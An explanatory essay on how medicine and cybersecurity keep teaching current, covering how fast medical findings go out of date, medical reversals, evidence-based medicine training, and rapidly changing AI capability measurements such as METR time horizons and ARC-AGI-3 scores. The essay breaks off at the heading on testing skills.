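# How medical and cybersecurity education keep courses current, and what AI safety teaching can take from them

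## Why courses fall behind, and who teaches AI safety

Doctors, nurses and cybersecurity staff work with knowledge that keeps changing after they qualify. Treatments fall out of use, and attackers find new ways into computer networks. Teachers in both fields have therefore developed ways to keep courses and former students up to date. Medical researchers have estimated how quickly clinical findings lose their validity, sometimes as a "half-life". Professional boards issue certificates that expire. Security organisations publish lists of known attack methods in numbered versions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, medical and biology teachers taught from papers that no journal had yet checked.

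AI safety teachers have the same problem and much less experience handling it. AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems. Alignment is the part concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Much of AI safety lies outside alignment, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. For example, a model that did exactly what its user wanted could still help that user build a weapon. How much AI safety teachers can borrow from the older fields depends on what their courses look like and which parts go out of date.

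### Who teaches AI safety

University courses carry credit and end in a grade. They usually run for a term of ten to fifteen weeks, and a department often has to approve the course description months before the first lecture. This format gives students time to learn and a lecturer who is responsible for the content, but it is somewhat less flexible.

Student groups run shorter, non-credit programmes. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is an eight-week reading group that meets weekly in small sections led by experienced teaching assistants. Members do no work between meetings. The spring 2026 curriculum opens with a self-paced primer on machine learning and a week on where AI is heading. The next two weeks cover alignment, one on developers who specify the wrong goal and the other on models that learn a different goal from the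 specified one or feign compliance. Later weeks deal with threats such as bioterrorism and cyberwarfare, with ways to oversee and test models, and with law and policy.

BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit founded in 2022, teaches free online courses. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. In each of the six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion led by an AI safety expert. They study how developers train models on human feedback, how researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, and how to contain a model that might not be aligned. BlueDot Impact uses much the same format for its courses on AI governance and biosecurity, and it has trained more than 10,000 people in all. Its staff also look for promising participants, introduce them to hiring managers and give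 some of them small grants. Many applicants want to learn which problems are still open so that they can work on one, perhaps at a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models), and an outdated course could send them to a problem that somebody has already solved.

Textbooks are the slowest format to update. *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (AISES) is a textbook available as a download and in print, with an accompanying course. The book's eight chapters begin with catastrophic risks and the basics of AI, move on to safety engineering and game theory, and end with governance. Course participants spend the last four weeks on their own projects, and AISES's *Featured Projects* lists the best from each cohort.

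### How a course is made, and how its parts age

Whatever a course's format, someone has to decide its aims, syllabus, readings, exercises and assessment. The aims are what students should be able to do by the end, and the syllabus divides the material into topics and weeks. Readings provide most of the content, exercises give students practice, and assessment measures whether they have met the aims.

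Course aims tend to last. "Explain why a system rewarded for a stand-in measure may neglect the real goal" would have been a sensible aim ten years ago and still is. A syllabus changes when researchers start or abandon a line of work, which usually takes years. Parts of a single syllabus can go out of date at different rates, as the AISES table of contents shows. Its chapter on safety engineering draws on accident models from other industries, and its chapter on collective action uses game theory that is older than modern AI, so neither will need much revision soon. However, the second chapter's section on the speed of AI development could be wrong within months.

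Readings go out of date as fast as the claims in them. A paper that sets out an argument stays useful for a long time, but one that reports what the best models can and cannot do only describes the models available when it was written, however good its method. Exercises have a further weakness because they depend on something working during class. If students are supposed to get a chatbot to make a particular mistake, the exercise fails once the company fixes that mistake, and the teacher may not find out until class.

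Outdated assessments are easier to miss. If a marking key is based on last year's facts, students who have read this year's lose marks. Projects such as those in the AISES course avoid this problem because students choose current topics themselves, but the marker must also be up to date on those topics.

The parts of a course also depend on one another. If a teacher replaces a paper in week three, an exercise in week five and an exam question may still assume the old one. A course can therefore assign current papers and still test students on outdated material.

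### How fast the subject moves

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the "time horizon" of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. An AI agent (a model with tools that let it act over many steps) then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage,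 not how long the agent can run. The result doesn't carry over directly to other kinds of work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier ones.

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of H today will be H × 2^(t/3.6) after t months. It would grow by roughly 40% during an eight-week reading group, almost double during a fifteen-week term, and grow tenfold in a year. If a textbook went three years between editions, the horizon would grow by a factor of about a thousand in that time.

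The growth rate of METR's time horizons is safer to teach than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

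METR has had trouble keeping up as well. Between March 2025 and May 2026, it added new models to its time horizons page fifteen times. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements, and in May it warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. MIT AI Alignment's spring curriculum includes forecasting from time horizons, so anyone teaching that topic was relying on a page that changed during the spring.

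The trend also affects homework. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a newcomer with no background knowledge of the project could finish in two hours, and a student is in much the same position. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, already had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A teacher who set a two-hour programming task as homework that autumn could no longer take a working answer as proof that the student had learned anything.

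The other measurement is ARC-AGI-3, a test announced on 25 March 2026 by ARC Prize, an organisation that designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans scored 100% and frontier AI 0.26% at launch. Two newer models still scored below 1% in an ARC Prize analysis from May, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

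Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one in early September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups by November.

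The gap between the two setups comes from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that sets its tools and memory. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions. ARC Prize reports both results because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. A slide showing a single percentage would need a footnote naming the harness used.

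A lecturer could correctly have told a class in April that frontier models could barely begin these games, but by September that claim was badly wrong. Even the test's makers had expected models that succeeded to need far more moves than people, but on the adapted setup GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize is now working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027.

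### Why teachers have no ready filter

In most sciences, teachers who cannot check every new result can rely on peer review, in which independent experts assess a paper before a journal publishes it. Reviewers can ask for more experiments or more modest conclusions, and the editor can reject the paper. Scheifele, Tsotakos and Wolyniak (2021), in *Preprint articles as a tool for teaching data analysis and scientific communication*, describe the purpose of peer review as assuring quality and keeping poor research out of public discussion. Peer review means that someone with relevant knowledge and, ideally, no stake in the result has read the paper closely, though it does not guarantee that the paper is right.

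A preprint is a complete research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists have had a preprint server, arXiv, since 1991. Servers for biology and medicine followed in 2013 and 2019. Scheifele and colleagues cite a count of 4,012 authors on the biology server in 2014 and 106,231 in 2018. Most preprints are later published in a journal, so a biology teacher can generally wait for the reviewed version.

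Waiting for peer review works less well in AI safety. Machine learning conferences review some safety research, but review often takes months. If ARC Prize had sent its March results to a journal that took half a year, GPT-6 Astra would have overtaken them before they were published. Much of the important material never goes to a journal. METR posted its November findings on its own website, and ARC Prize reported on GPT-6 Astra in a blog post. The people ARC Prize thanks for reviewing that post early include François Chollet, who devised the test. Such reviewers may well be careful, but they are not independent.

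Reports from frontier labs are even harder to evaluate. The company that writes the report also sells the model, and outsiders often cannot repeat the work because they lack access to the training data or to unreleased versions. According to The Next Web, OpenAI based its talk of an era of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can learn whatever a person can) on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize, which published the 62.7% alongside it, wrote that it was not claiming the model was AGI. A teacher who had read only OpenAI's announcement would have given students the correct score along with a conclusion that was contested.

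Outside checks do happen. ErnestScribbler's analysis, posted nine days after METR's November post, is what a reviewer might have requested. But it appeared on a web forum under a username, and an AI had written most of its code. A teacher has to find the analysis and then decide whether to trust it as well as the original.

### Three ways to respond

The obvious remedy is to update the content. In medicine, this includes reviews of the evidence that researchers revise as new studies come in. In cybersecurity, it includes versioned threat lists and exercises that instructors rebuild as attacks change. This work is continual and usually falls to a few people who have other duties. It also doesn't help students who have already taken the course.

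Alternatively, a course can teach students to keep their own knowledge current. Medical schools train students to search for studies and judge their methods, and some teachers used preprints for the same purpose during the pandemic. If the skill lasts, students can use it long after the reading list is out of date, but that is quite uncertain because beginners often lack the background to see what is wrong with a paper. The training also takes time from the rest of the course, and BlueDot Impact's technical course has only twelve hours of discussion in total.

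Finally, an outside body can require practitioners and courses to stay current, through certificates that expire, repeated exams or accreditation (formal approval of a course against a published standard). This reaches people who would not do so on their own. The body must be able to withhold something people need, such as a licence to practise. BlueDot Impact gives participants certificates of completion, but nobody needs a certificate to work in AI safety.

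## How fast medical knowledge goes out of date

How often a teacher has to revise a course depends on how quickly its contents stop being true. Medical researchers have measured this at anywhere from a few years to several decades, largely because they counted different things. The often-quoted figure that medical knowledge doubles every 73 days is not based on any measurement.

The term "half-life of knowledge" is older than the medical studies. According to The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong*, the economist Fritz Machlup coined it in 1962 for the time it takes new truths to supersede half of what a field knows. The term borrows from radioactive decay, where half of whatever remains disappears in each half-life. Researchers can check whether medical findings follow the same pattern.

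### How Poynard measured a half-life

In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) asked specialists whether the conclusions of 474 research articles were still true. The articles dated from 1945 to 1999 and covered cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and hepatitis (inflammation of the liver).

*Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010) describes the method in more detail. The team divided the years into eleven five-year periods and took 20 non-randomised studies from each, half from *The Lancet* and half from *Gastroenterology*. They also looked for 20 randomised trials per period, but the two journals had too few before 1970, so for those years they used every trial they could find. They then added 84 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials into one estimate.

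The researchers copied the one conclusion from each abstract that best summed up the findings, changing only outdated terms and redundant words. Six hospital liver specialists, aged 31 to 65, then read the conclusions in random order, without knowing when each was published, who wrote it or what method the study used. Each specialist marked every conclusion as true, obsolete but not false, or false. Three of the six votes were enough to place a conclusion in a category. Nine conclusions tied between true and not true, and these were counted as true.

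The votes alone don't show how long a conclusion lasts, because by 2000 a paper from 1995 had had only five years to fail. Poynard and colleagues dealt with this by using survival analysis (statistics for the time until an event, when some cases have not yet had it). Their technique, the Kaplan–Meier method, works through the ages one at a time. Suppose 100 conclusions reach the age of ten and two fail at that age, so 98% survive. Eight of the survivors are too recent to have reached eleven. That leaves 90 at the age of eleven, and if three of them fail, 96.7% survive. The chance of surviving both years is 0.98 × 0.967, or about 95%. Recent papers count for as long as they have existed and then drop out of the calculation. Repeating the multiplication for every age gives a curve, and the half-life is the age at which the curve reaches 50%.

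In 2000, the specialists considered 285 of the 474 conclusions (60%) true, 91 (19%) obsolete and 98 (21%) false. The half-life was 45 years. Hall and Platell's 1997 study of surgical research, based on abstracts from 1935 to 1994, also found a half-life of 45 years. According to The Rheumatologist, they estimated a loss of 0.75% a year. A constant loss at that rate would take about 92 years to remove half the findings, so the agreement between the two studies is less impressive than it looks.

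Clough (2002) wrote in *Keeping up with medical ‘truth’*, in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, that by retirement "half of what you learned in medical school will be false or obsolete". This goes well beyond Poynard's data, which cover only research conclusions about two groups of liver disease. Medical students also learn a good deal of anatomy and physiology that rests on much older and firmer evidence. Nearly half of the conclusions that failed were obsolete rather than false, meaning that doctors had stopped relying on them although no one had shown them to be wrong.

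Conclusions from better-designed studies lasted no longer than others, contrary to what Poynard and colleagues had expected. Negative conclusions did last longer than positive ones. Among randomised trials, 68% of negative conclusions survived for 50 years, against 14% of positive ones. In their later paper, Poynard and colleagues suggest that if most published research findings are false, as the epidemiologist John Ioannidis has argued, a report of no effect is more likely to be right in the first place. Negative conclusions also rarely become obsolete, because there is no working treatment for a better one to replace. The specialists judged only 2% of them obsolete, compared with 25% of positive ones.

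### The dating problem

The 2002 study dated failures inaccurately. The specialists said whether a conclusion was true in 2000, but not when it had stopped being true, and the analysis treated every failure as if it had happened in 2000. A 1950 paper refuted in 1965 still counted as having lasted 50 years. Critics pointed out that this would make conclusions look longer-lived than they were.

When the team updated the study in 2009, they estimated the year each failed conclusion became false or obsolete. They also asked a panel of five, three of whom had been on the original panel of six, to reconsider the verdicts. Only five conclusions changed category in nearly a decade, leaving 284 true, 90 obsolete and 100 false. The reported half-life was still 45 years.

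The new dates did change one of the study's most surprising results. In the 2002 analysis, only 57% of conclusions from meta-analyses had survived for 20 years, against 87% for non-randomised studies and 85% for randomised trials. This was awkward for supporters of evidence-based medicine, who rank meta-analyses of good trials among the strongest evidence. But the old dating rule could have produced much of the gap by itself. All the meta-analyses dated from 1980 or later, so the rule counted any that failed as failing within 20 years, while a refuted paper from the 1950s counted as having lasted at least 40 years, however soon someone had refuted it.

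With estimated dates, the gap disappeared. At 25 years, 87% of the conclusions from meta-analyses had survived, compared with 92% for randomised trials and 87% for non-randomised studies, and the differences were not statistically significant (P = 0.33). Poynard and colleagues wrote that the new dates had not changed which factors were linked to survival, but their own figures don't support that for meta-analyses. The 2002 result is therefore best cited with the later one.

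The study's other weaknesses include an arbitrary choice of specialists, which the team acknowledged, and its reliance on estimated dates. The articles also came mainly from two selective journals in one specialty. Even within that specialty, how long conclusions survived seemed to depend on the type of research. The team found that 18% of conclusions about diagnosis survived for 50 years, compared with 50% of those about treatment, although the difference was weaker after adjusting for other factors.

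### Do findings decay at a constant rate?

If findings decayed like a radioactive substance, the share surviving after t years would be

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the half-life. With h = 45, the formula gives 0.5^(20/45), or 73%, after 20 years and 54% after 40. Poynard's updated curve stood at 85% after 20 years (95% confidence interval 83% to 89%) and 52% after 40 (47% to 57%). The formula does well at 40 years, as it should so close to the half-life. At 20 years it predicts far too many failures.

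The loss was therefore slow at first and faster later, so the single half-life of 45 years doesn't fit either period. In the first 20 years, the share of conclusions remaining fell from 100% to 85%. That is a loss of about 0.8% of the remaining conclusions each year, which would give a half-life of 85 years if it continued. In the next 20 years, the share fell from 85% to 52%, a loss of about 2.4% a year, which corresponds to a half-life of 28 years.

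There are at least two possible explanations. Findings may hold up for a while, until someone develops a better treatment or runs a larger trial. Or the early papers may have been worse. Only papers from before 1970 could be 40 years old by 2009, and Poynard and colleagues rated the methods of studies since 1980 as much better. If that is the explanation, today's findings might never go through the faster decline. Any failures that the team still dated too late would bend the curve in the same direction. The data can't separate these possibilities, so it would be a mistake to use the half-life to estimate how much of a five-year-old course is wrong. The formula gives 7%, and the observed curve suggests about half that.

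### When a review needs updating

A systematic review (a summary of all the studies on a question, found and assessed by a method stated in advance) seems to age much faster. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005. Each pooled randomised or near-randomised trials of a drug, device or procedure, and the reviews had a median of 13 studies and 2,663 participants.

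The researchers looked for signals, meaning later evidence important enough to justify updating a review. A signal was quantitative if the pooled result gained or lost statistical significance, or the size of the effect changed by at least half, for one of the review's main outcomes or for deaths. Qualitative signals included news of a harm, a very different description of how well the treatment worked, or a caveat that would affect doctors' decisions.

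Signals appeared for 57 of the reviews, and the median time to a signal was 5.5 years. The signal came in less than two years for 23% and in less than one year for 15%, and 7% already had one on the day of publication. Publishing delays account for much of this early dating. Counting from the end of the literature search, only 4% of reviews had a signal within a year. Readers can judge how current a review is from the date of its last search rather than its publication date, because it covers only the evidence found by then.

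The constant-decay formula happens to work better here. With h = 5.5, it predicts that 22% of reviews will have a signal within two years, almost exactly what Shojania and colleagues observed. It can't account for the 7% of reviews that already had a signal at publication, because it assumes that every review is current at that point. A single rate also doesn't suit every subject, since reviews of cardiovascular treatments were 2.7 times as likely as others to receive a signal at any given time.

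The 45-year and 5.5-year estimates of how long medical knowledge lasts come from studies that looked for different events. Suppose a review finds that a drug cuts strokes by 10%, and new trials raise the estimate to 16%. The effect has grown by more than half, so Shojania's team would record a signal, but a specialist on Poynard's panel who read "the drug prevents strokes" would still mark it true. A review can also go out of date in more ways than a single sentence can, because it has several outcomes, each with a number attached. The 5.5 years is roughly how long a precise summary of the evidence stays adequate, and the 45 years is how long the headline conclusion stays acceptable.

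Recommendations to doctors go out of date at their own rate. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* reports that those in continually updated guidelines lasted a median of 739 days during the pandemic. A teacher has to choose the measure that fits what students are asked to learn. If students must remember an effect size, the short figure applies.

### Why the age of citations is a poor guide

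Citations are easier to count than votes by specialists. *The "impact factor" revisited* defines the usual "citation half-life" as the median age of the articles that authors cite in a given year. Chow, Tateishi and colleagues took a related approach in *Does knowledge have a half-life?* (2023). They sampled 726 research articles from five medical and three general science journals between 1996 and 2020, and recorded the age of 17,895 references in the introductions and discussions.

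The references had a mean age of 7.5 years. In the medical journals, 76% of references were less than about a decade old, compared with 72% in the science journals. Less than a tenth of references were 20 or more years old. The mean age rose by about three weeks a year over the period, although the researchers had expected older work to become rarer.

Chow and colleagues use "knowledge half-life" to mean the tendency to discount older research in favour of newer work, and they don't calculate a half-life in years. Their interest began when a peer reviewer objected to a good paper from 2005 because it was "old". They point out that some of the strongest evidence in suicide prevention, on restricting access to the means of suicide, is decades old and still sound. Authors may leave out an old but correct paper because a newer review covers it, because they can't get hold of it, or because they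 assume reviewers want recent references.

Growth alone can also make references look young. If the number of papers in a field doubles every ten years, half of all its papers are less than ten years old. References picked at random from the whole literature would then have a citation half-life of ten years, even if every finding still held.

Researchers use the word "recent" loosely. BMJ Group describes an analysis of roughly a thousand references that researchers had called recent. Almost one in five was at least ten years old. The median age was around two years in fields such as critical care and infectious diseases, and between 8.5 and 14 years in nephrology (kidney medicine), veterinary medicine and dentistry. A teacher can learn from these figures what researchers in a field are reading, but they are weak evidence about which parts of a syllabus have become wrong.

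### Treatments that turned out not to work

Some researchers have looked directly for medical reversals, in which a randomised trial shows that a practice doctors already use is no better than an earlier or lesser one. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) includes compression stockings as an example. National guidelines recommended thigh-length stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the leg. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events affected 5% of the wearers and 1% of the others.

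Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read ten years of original articles in one leading journal. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 reversed it and 138 confirmed it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched three journals and excluded any reversal that a later systematic review had refuted. Researchers have since applied similar methods to single specialties, including cancer (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*) and Poynard's field, gastroenterology and hepatology (*An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology*).

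| Source | Articles examined | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 (one from 2011) | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* | Six specialist journals, 2015–2019 | 212 | 52 | 25% |
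| Haslam and colleagues | Three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The 40% is a share of the practices that researchers tested, and it probably overstates the share of all medicine that doesn't work. Researchers seldom pay for a large trial of something that everybody has good reason to trust, so the practices they test are probably shakier than average. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* makes the same point about the denominator and reports that reversals in guidelines are infrequent. They could be infrequent partly because most of the recommendations rest on low-quality evidence that researchers may rarely test, and because specialist societies can be slow to drop advice after a trial has gone against it.

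Following a fixed set of findings forward avoids part of this problem. In *Medical reversals in primary health care*, Ruchon (2019) examined 408 randomised trials that a service for family doctors had summarised between 2002 and 2007. In 2019, pairs of physicians compared each result with the current evidence in reference works such as DynaMed and classed 34 of the trials (8.3%) as reversed. At a constant rate, that would mean a half-life of roughly a century, but a dozen or so years of follow-up is too short to support that projection. The service had chosen its trials for their relevance to family doctors, and Ruchon did not count results that had become obsolete without being reversed.

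Famous findings held up less well. Ioannidis followed up 45 highly cited studies that claimed a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven and found smaller effects for another seven, according to *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*. Teachers tend to assign highly cited studies like these.

Haslam and colleagues also estimated how long doctors had been using each cancer practice before the trial that reversed it. The median was nine years and the longest was 50. These are minimum figures because the researchers counted from the earliest published proof of use they found. Reversals can also happen sooner. In 2016, US regulators gave accelerated approval to olaratumab, a drug for a type of cancer called sarcoma, based on a small trial, and thousands of patients received it. A larger trial in 2019 found no improvement in survival, and the manufacturer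 withdrew the drug. A lecturer who taught olaratumab in 2017 was passing on the best evidence available, and choosing readings more carefully would not have revealed the mistake before the larger trial reported.

### The 73-day claim

Densen (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities Facing Medical Education*, wrote that the doubling time of medical knowledge was an estimated 50 years in 1950, seven years in 1980 and 3.5 years in 2010. The projection for 2020 was 0.2 years, or 73 days. Densen cites no source for these numbers and does not explain what counts as a unit of knowledge.

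The figures are also inconsistent with one another. Densen wrote that what students learned in their first three years would be just 6% of what was known in 2020. That is about one sixteenth, which implies four doublings in ten years. But if the doubling time fell steadily from 3.5 years to 0.2 years (73 days) over the decade, knowledge would double between eight and nine times, and what was known in 2010 would make up about 0.25% of the total in 2020. After that, a 73-day doubling time would multiply medical knowledge by 32 every year.

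In *Medical misinformation and “The Bellman’s Fallacy” in the Internet Era*, Tabor, a physician who has worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, traced how the claim spread and found that Densen had provided no evidence for either the 73 days or the 6%. Tabor searched Google for the doubling time of medical information in August 2023 and got 20 relevant results. Nineteen repeated the 73-day figure, 14 of them citing Densen and five citing no source. A review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year had also repeated it, but changed the date from 2020 to 2010. The fallacy in Tabor's title is named after a Lewis Carroll character who believes that anything he says three times is true.

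Papers still cite the 73-day figure. *Precision education*, a 2025 article on reforming medical training, gives the doubling time as about 73 days in 2021, presenting Densen's projection as a measurement. *The relationship between assessment methods and self-directed learning readiness in medical education*, from 2016, cites the 73 days alongside Shojania's 5.5 years, as though both described how fast medical information changes. But Densen was writing about how fast knowledge grows, while Shojania's team measured how fast it goes out of date. If a field grows from 1,000 sound findings to 2,000, a graduate who knew the first 1,000 now knows half the field, but everything they learned is still true. A field could also stay the same size while researchers overturned half its findings.

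*The augmented physician*, a 2026 article on AI in medicine, repeats the popular doubling times but applies them to the volume of publications, which it distinguishes from validated clinical knowledge. Much of the new material is refinements within subspecialties, exploratory results and studies of narrow patient groups, while the main approach to conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and acute chest pain stays stable for long periods.

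Growth and decay also make different work for a teacher. As a field grows, teachers have to decide what to leave out. They also have to notice when findings fail and remove them, which a lecturer who only adds new papers will never do. Densen's advice was about growth. He argued that adding material or teaching time would not keep up, so medical schools should decide which core concepts every student needs and return to them repeatedly throughout the degree. This is sensible at almost any rate of growth, so it doesn't depend on the 73-day figure.

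## Teaching medical students to find and judge evidence

A doctor who qualifies at 25 may practise for another 40 years, and lecturers cannot update former students whenever a finding from the course turns out to be wrong. Evidence-based medicine (EBM) means making clinical decisions by combining the best available research with clinical expertise and the patient's values. EBM courses teach students to find research relevant to a particular patient and judge how far they can trust it. These courses usually raise students' scores on tests of these skills, but it is much less certain whether they change what doctors do years later or how patients fare.

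### How it began at McMaster

Evidence-based medicine (EBM) started at McMaster University. In McGill's *In conversation with Gordon Guyatt* (2023), the McMaster physician recalls that David Sackett decided around 1980 that clinicians should learn to read the methods and results of research papers. Sackett called this critical appraisal, which means judging in a structured way whether a study's methods support its conclusion and whether it applies to the case at hand. It began as a classroom exercise, and Guyatt and others then took it onto the wards. In 1990 Guyatt became director of McMaster's internal medicine residency, where qualified doctors train as specialists, and needed a name for the new approach. The name "scientific medicine" outraged the department's laboratory scientists, but "evidence-based medicine" was better received.

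The name "evidence-based medicine" spread after the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group (Guyatt, Cairns and colleagues, 1992) published *Evidence-Based Medicine* in JAMA. The paper begins with a resident who admits a 43-year-old man after his first seizure. The man wants to know how likely he is to have another. In the old way, the resident asks a senior colleague, who says that the risk is high but can't put a number on it, and the patient goes home vaguely worried. In the new way, she realises that she doesn't know and searches a database in the library, which takes half an hour and costs $2.68. One of the 25 articles she finds looks directly relevant. She checks its methods against criteria she has learned and decides that the results apply to her patient. His risk of another seizure is between 43% and 51% in the first year, but if he goes 18 months without one, it probably falls below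 20%.

McMaster's residents spent every Wednesday afternoon learning to work this way. At the start of the year they went over the rules for judging review articles and studies of treatment, diagnosis and prognosis (the likely course of an illness). In each later session, they started with a patient's case and had to appraise and briefly present two relevant papers. The programme paid for computer searches on the wards. It also rated senior doctors on how often they backed their decisions with evidence, because residents were unlikely to keep a habit they never saw their seniors practise.

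The working group advised teachers to use only a few simple criteria, because published checklists could overwhelm beginners. The questions should cover common problems that the students were unsure about. Teachers should start with well-studied topics, because students who found no good evidence in their first few searches could conclude that the exercise was futile.

### One question in five steps

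Teachers now usually divide EBM into five steps: ask, acquire, appraise, apply and assess. Mr Jones, a patient in the working group's paper, has had a heart attack and might benefit from aspirin. His 4% risk of a major vascular event (such as another heart attack or a stroke) within a year and the 25% reduction from aspirin are the paper's figures from 1992. The other numbers below are invented to show the method, and none of this is current medical advice.

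"Is aspirin good for the heart?" is too vague to search for. Students learn to split a question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome, or PICO. Here the population is people who have recently had a heart attack, the intervention is low-dose aspirin, the comparison is no aspirin, and the outcome is a major vascular event within a year.

To acquire the evidence, the student turns those four parts into search terms. She first looks for a systematic review, which should cover all the trials, and if there isn't one, she looks for single trials. Suppose she finds a trial of 2,000 patients, half of whom took aspirin.

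She then appraises it. For a study of treatment, the working group suggested asking whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and whether they accounted for every patient at the end. Without random assignment, doctors may give a treatment mainly to healthier or sicker patients, and the results will partly reflect that difference. Missing patients matter because a few events can decide the result. Suppose the researchers recorded events in 40 of the 1,000 patients without aspirin and 30 of the 1,000 who took it. If they had lost touch with 20 of the aspirin patients, and ten of those had unrecorded events, the benefit would disappear.

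If the trial passes, the student works out the size of the effect:

Relative risk reduction = (4% − 3%) ÷ 4% = 25%

Absolute risk reduction = 4% − 3% = 1 percentage point

Number needed to treat = 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100

The number needed to treat is how many patients like Mr Jones must take aspirin for a year to prevent one event. Here it is 100, of whom three will have an event despite the aspirin and 96 would not have had one even without it.

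Chance could also explain a difference this small. The 95% confidence interval for the absolute reduction runs from −0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out that aspirin does slight harm. If a trial of 20,000 patients found the same percentages, the interval would narrow to 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the number needed to treat would lie between about 66 and 204. The working group took its 25% from a meta-analysis, which gets a larger sample by combining results from several randomised trials.

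To apply the result, the doctor works out what it means for a particular patient. If aspirin cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, it lowers a 1% risk by 0.25 percentage points, and doctors must treat 400 people at that risk to prevent one event. For people with a 12% risk, the number is 33. A headline about "25% fewer events" would be accurate for both groups. The doctor must also weigh the harms. If aspirin caused one serious bleed in every 500 patients, then treating 500 people like Mr Jones would prevent five events and cause one bleed. Mr Jones might readily accept that, but a patient who has already had a bleeding ulcer might not. The doctor also has to use ordinary medical knowledge to consider whether the patient is much older or sicker than the people in the trial.

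In the last step, the doctor assesses how things went, including whether Mr Jones is still taking the aspirin and whether he has had any bleeding. One patient's outcome can't show whether the decision was right, so the doctor might look back over 50 heart attack patients. If 41 of them had received aspirin or had a recorded reason not to, the other nine would be worth looking into. *Interventions, methods and outcome measures used in teaching evidence-based practice* (Nielsen, Løwe and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 81 studies which found that teachers cover this step less often than the other four.

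### Why some studies count for more

For questions about treatment, students learn to rank studies by design. Systematic reviews of randomised trials come first, followed by single randomised trials and then observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to patients without deciding who gets the treatment. Reports of a few cases, expert opinion and reasoning from biology come last. Reasoning from biology ranks low because a plausible mechanism can mislead doctors, as it did with compression stockings after a stroke.

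A study's design is only a starting point for judging its evidence. Guyatt lists several reasons to trust a randomised trial less: its methods may be biased, it may have too few patients, its results may conflict with those of other trials, or its patients may differ from the ones the doctor has in mind. Researchers may also have left unfavourable trials unpublished. But an observational study can provide strong evidence when the effect is very large. Doctors know without randomised trials that insulin works for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and that hip replacements help people with osteoarthritis.

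The best study design also depends on the question. The resident with the seizure patient needed a study that followed people after a first seizure, and a randomised drug trial would not have answered her question. For a diagnostic test, the working group told students to check whether the researchers had tried it on mild and severe cases and on people with similar conditions. Students were also to check whether the researchers had compared it with the best existing test without knowing that test's results.

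In the liver research that Poynard and colleagues followed, conclusions from well-designed studies did not last longer than others. Students who appraise a paper carefully learn how well the evidence supports its conclusion today, but they still have to check it again later.

### How teachers test these skills

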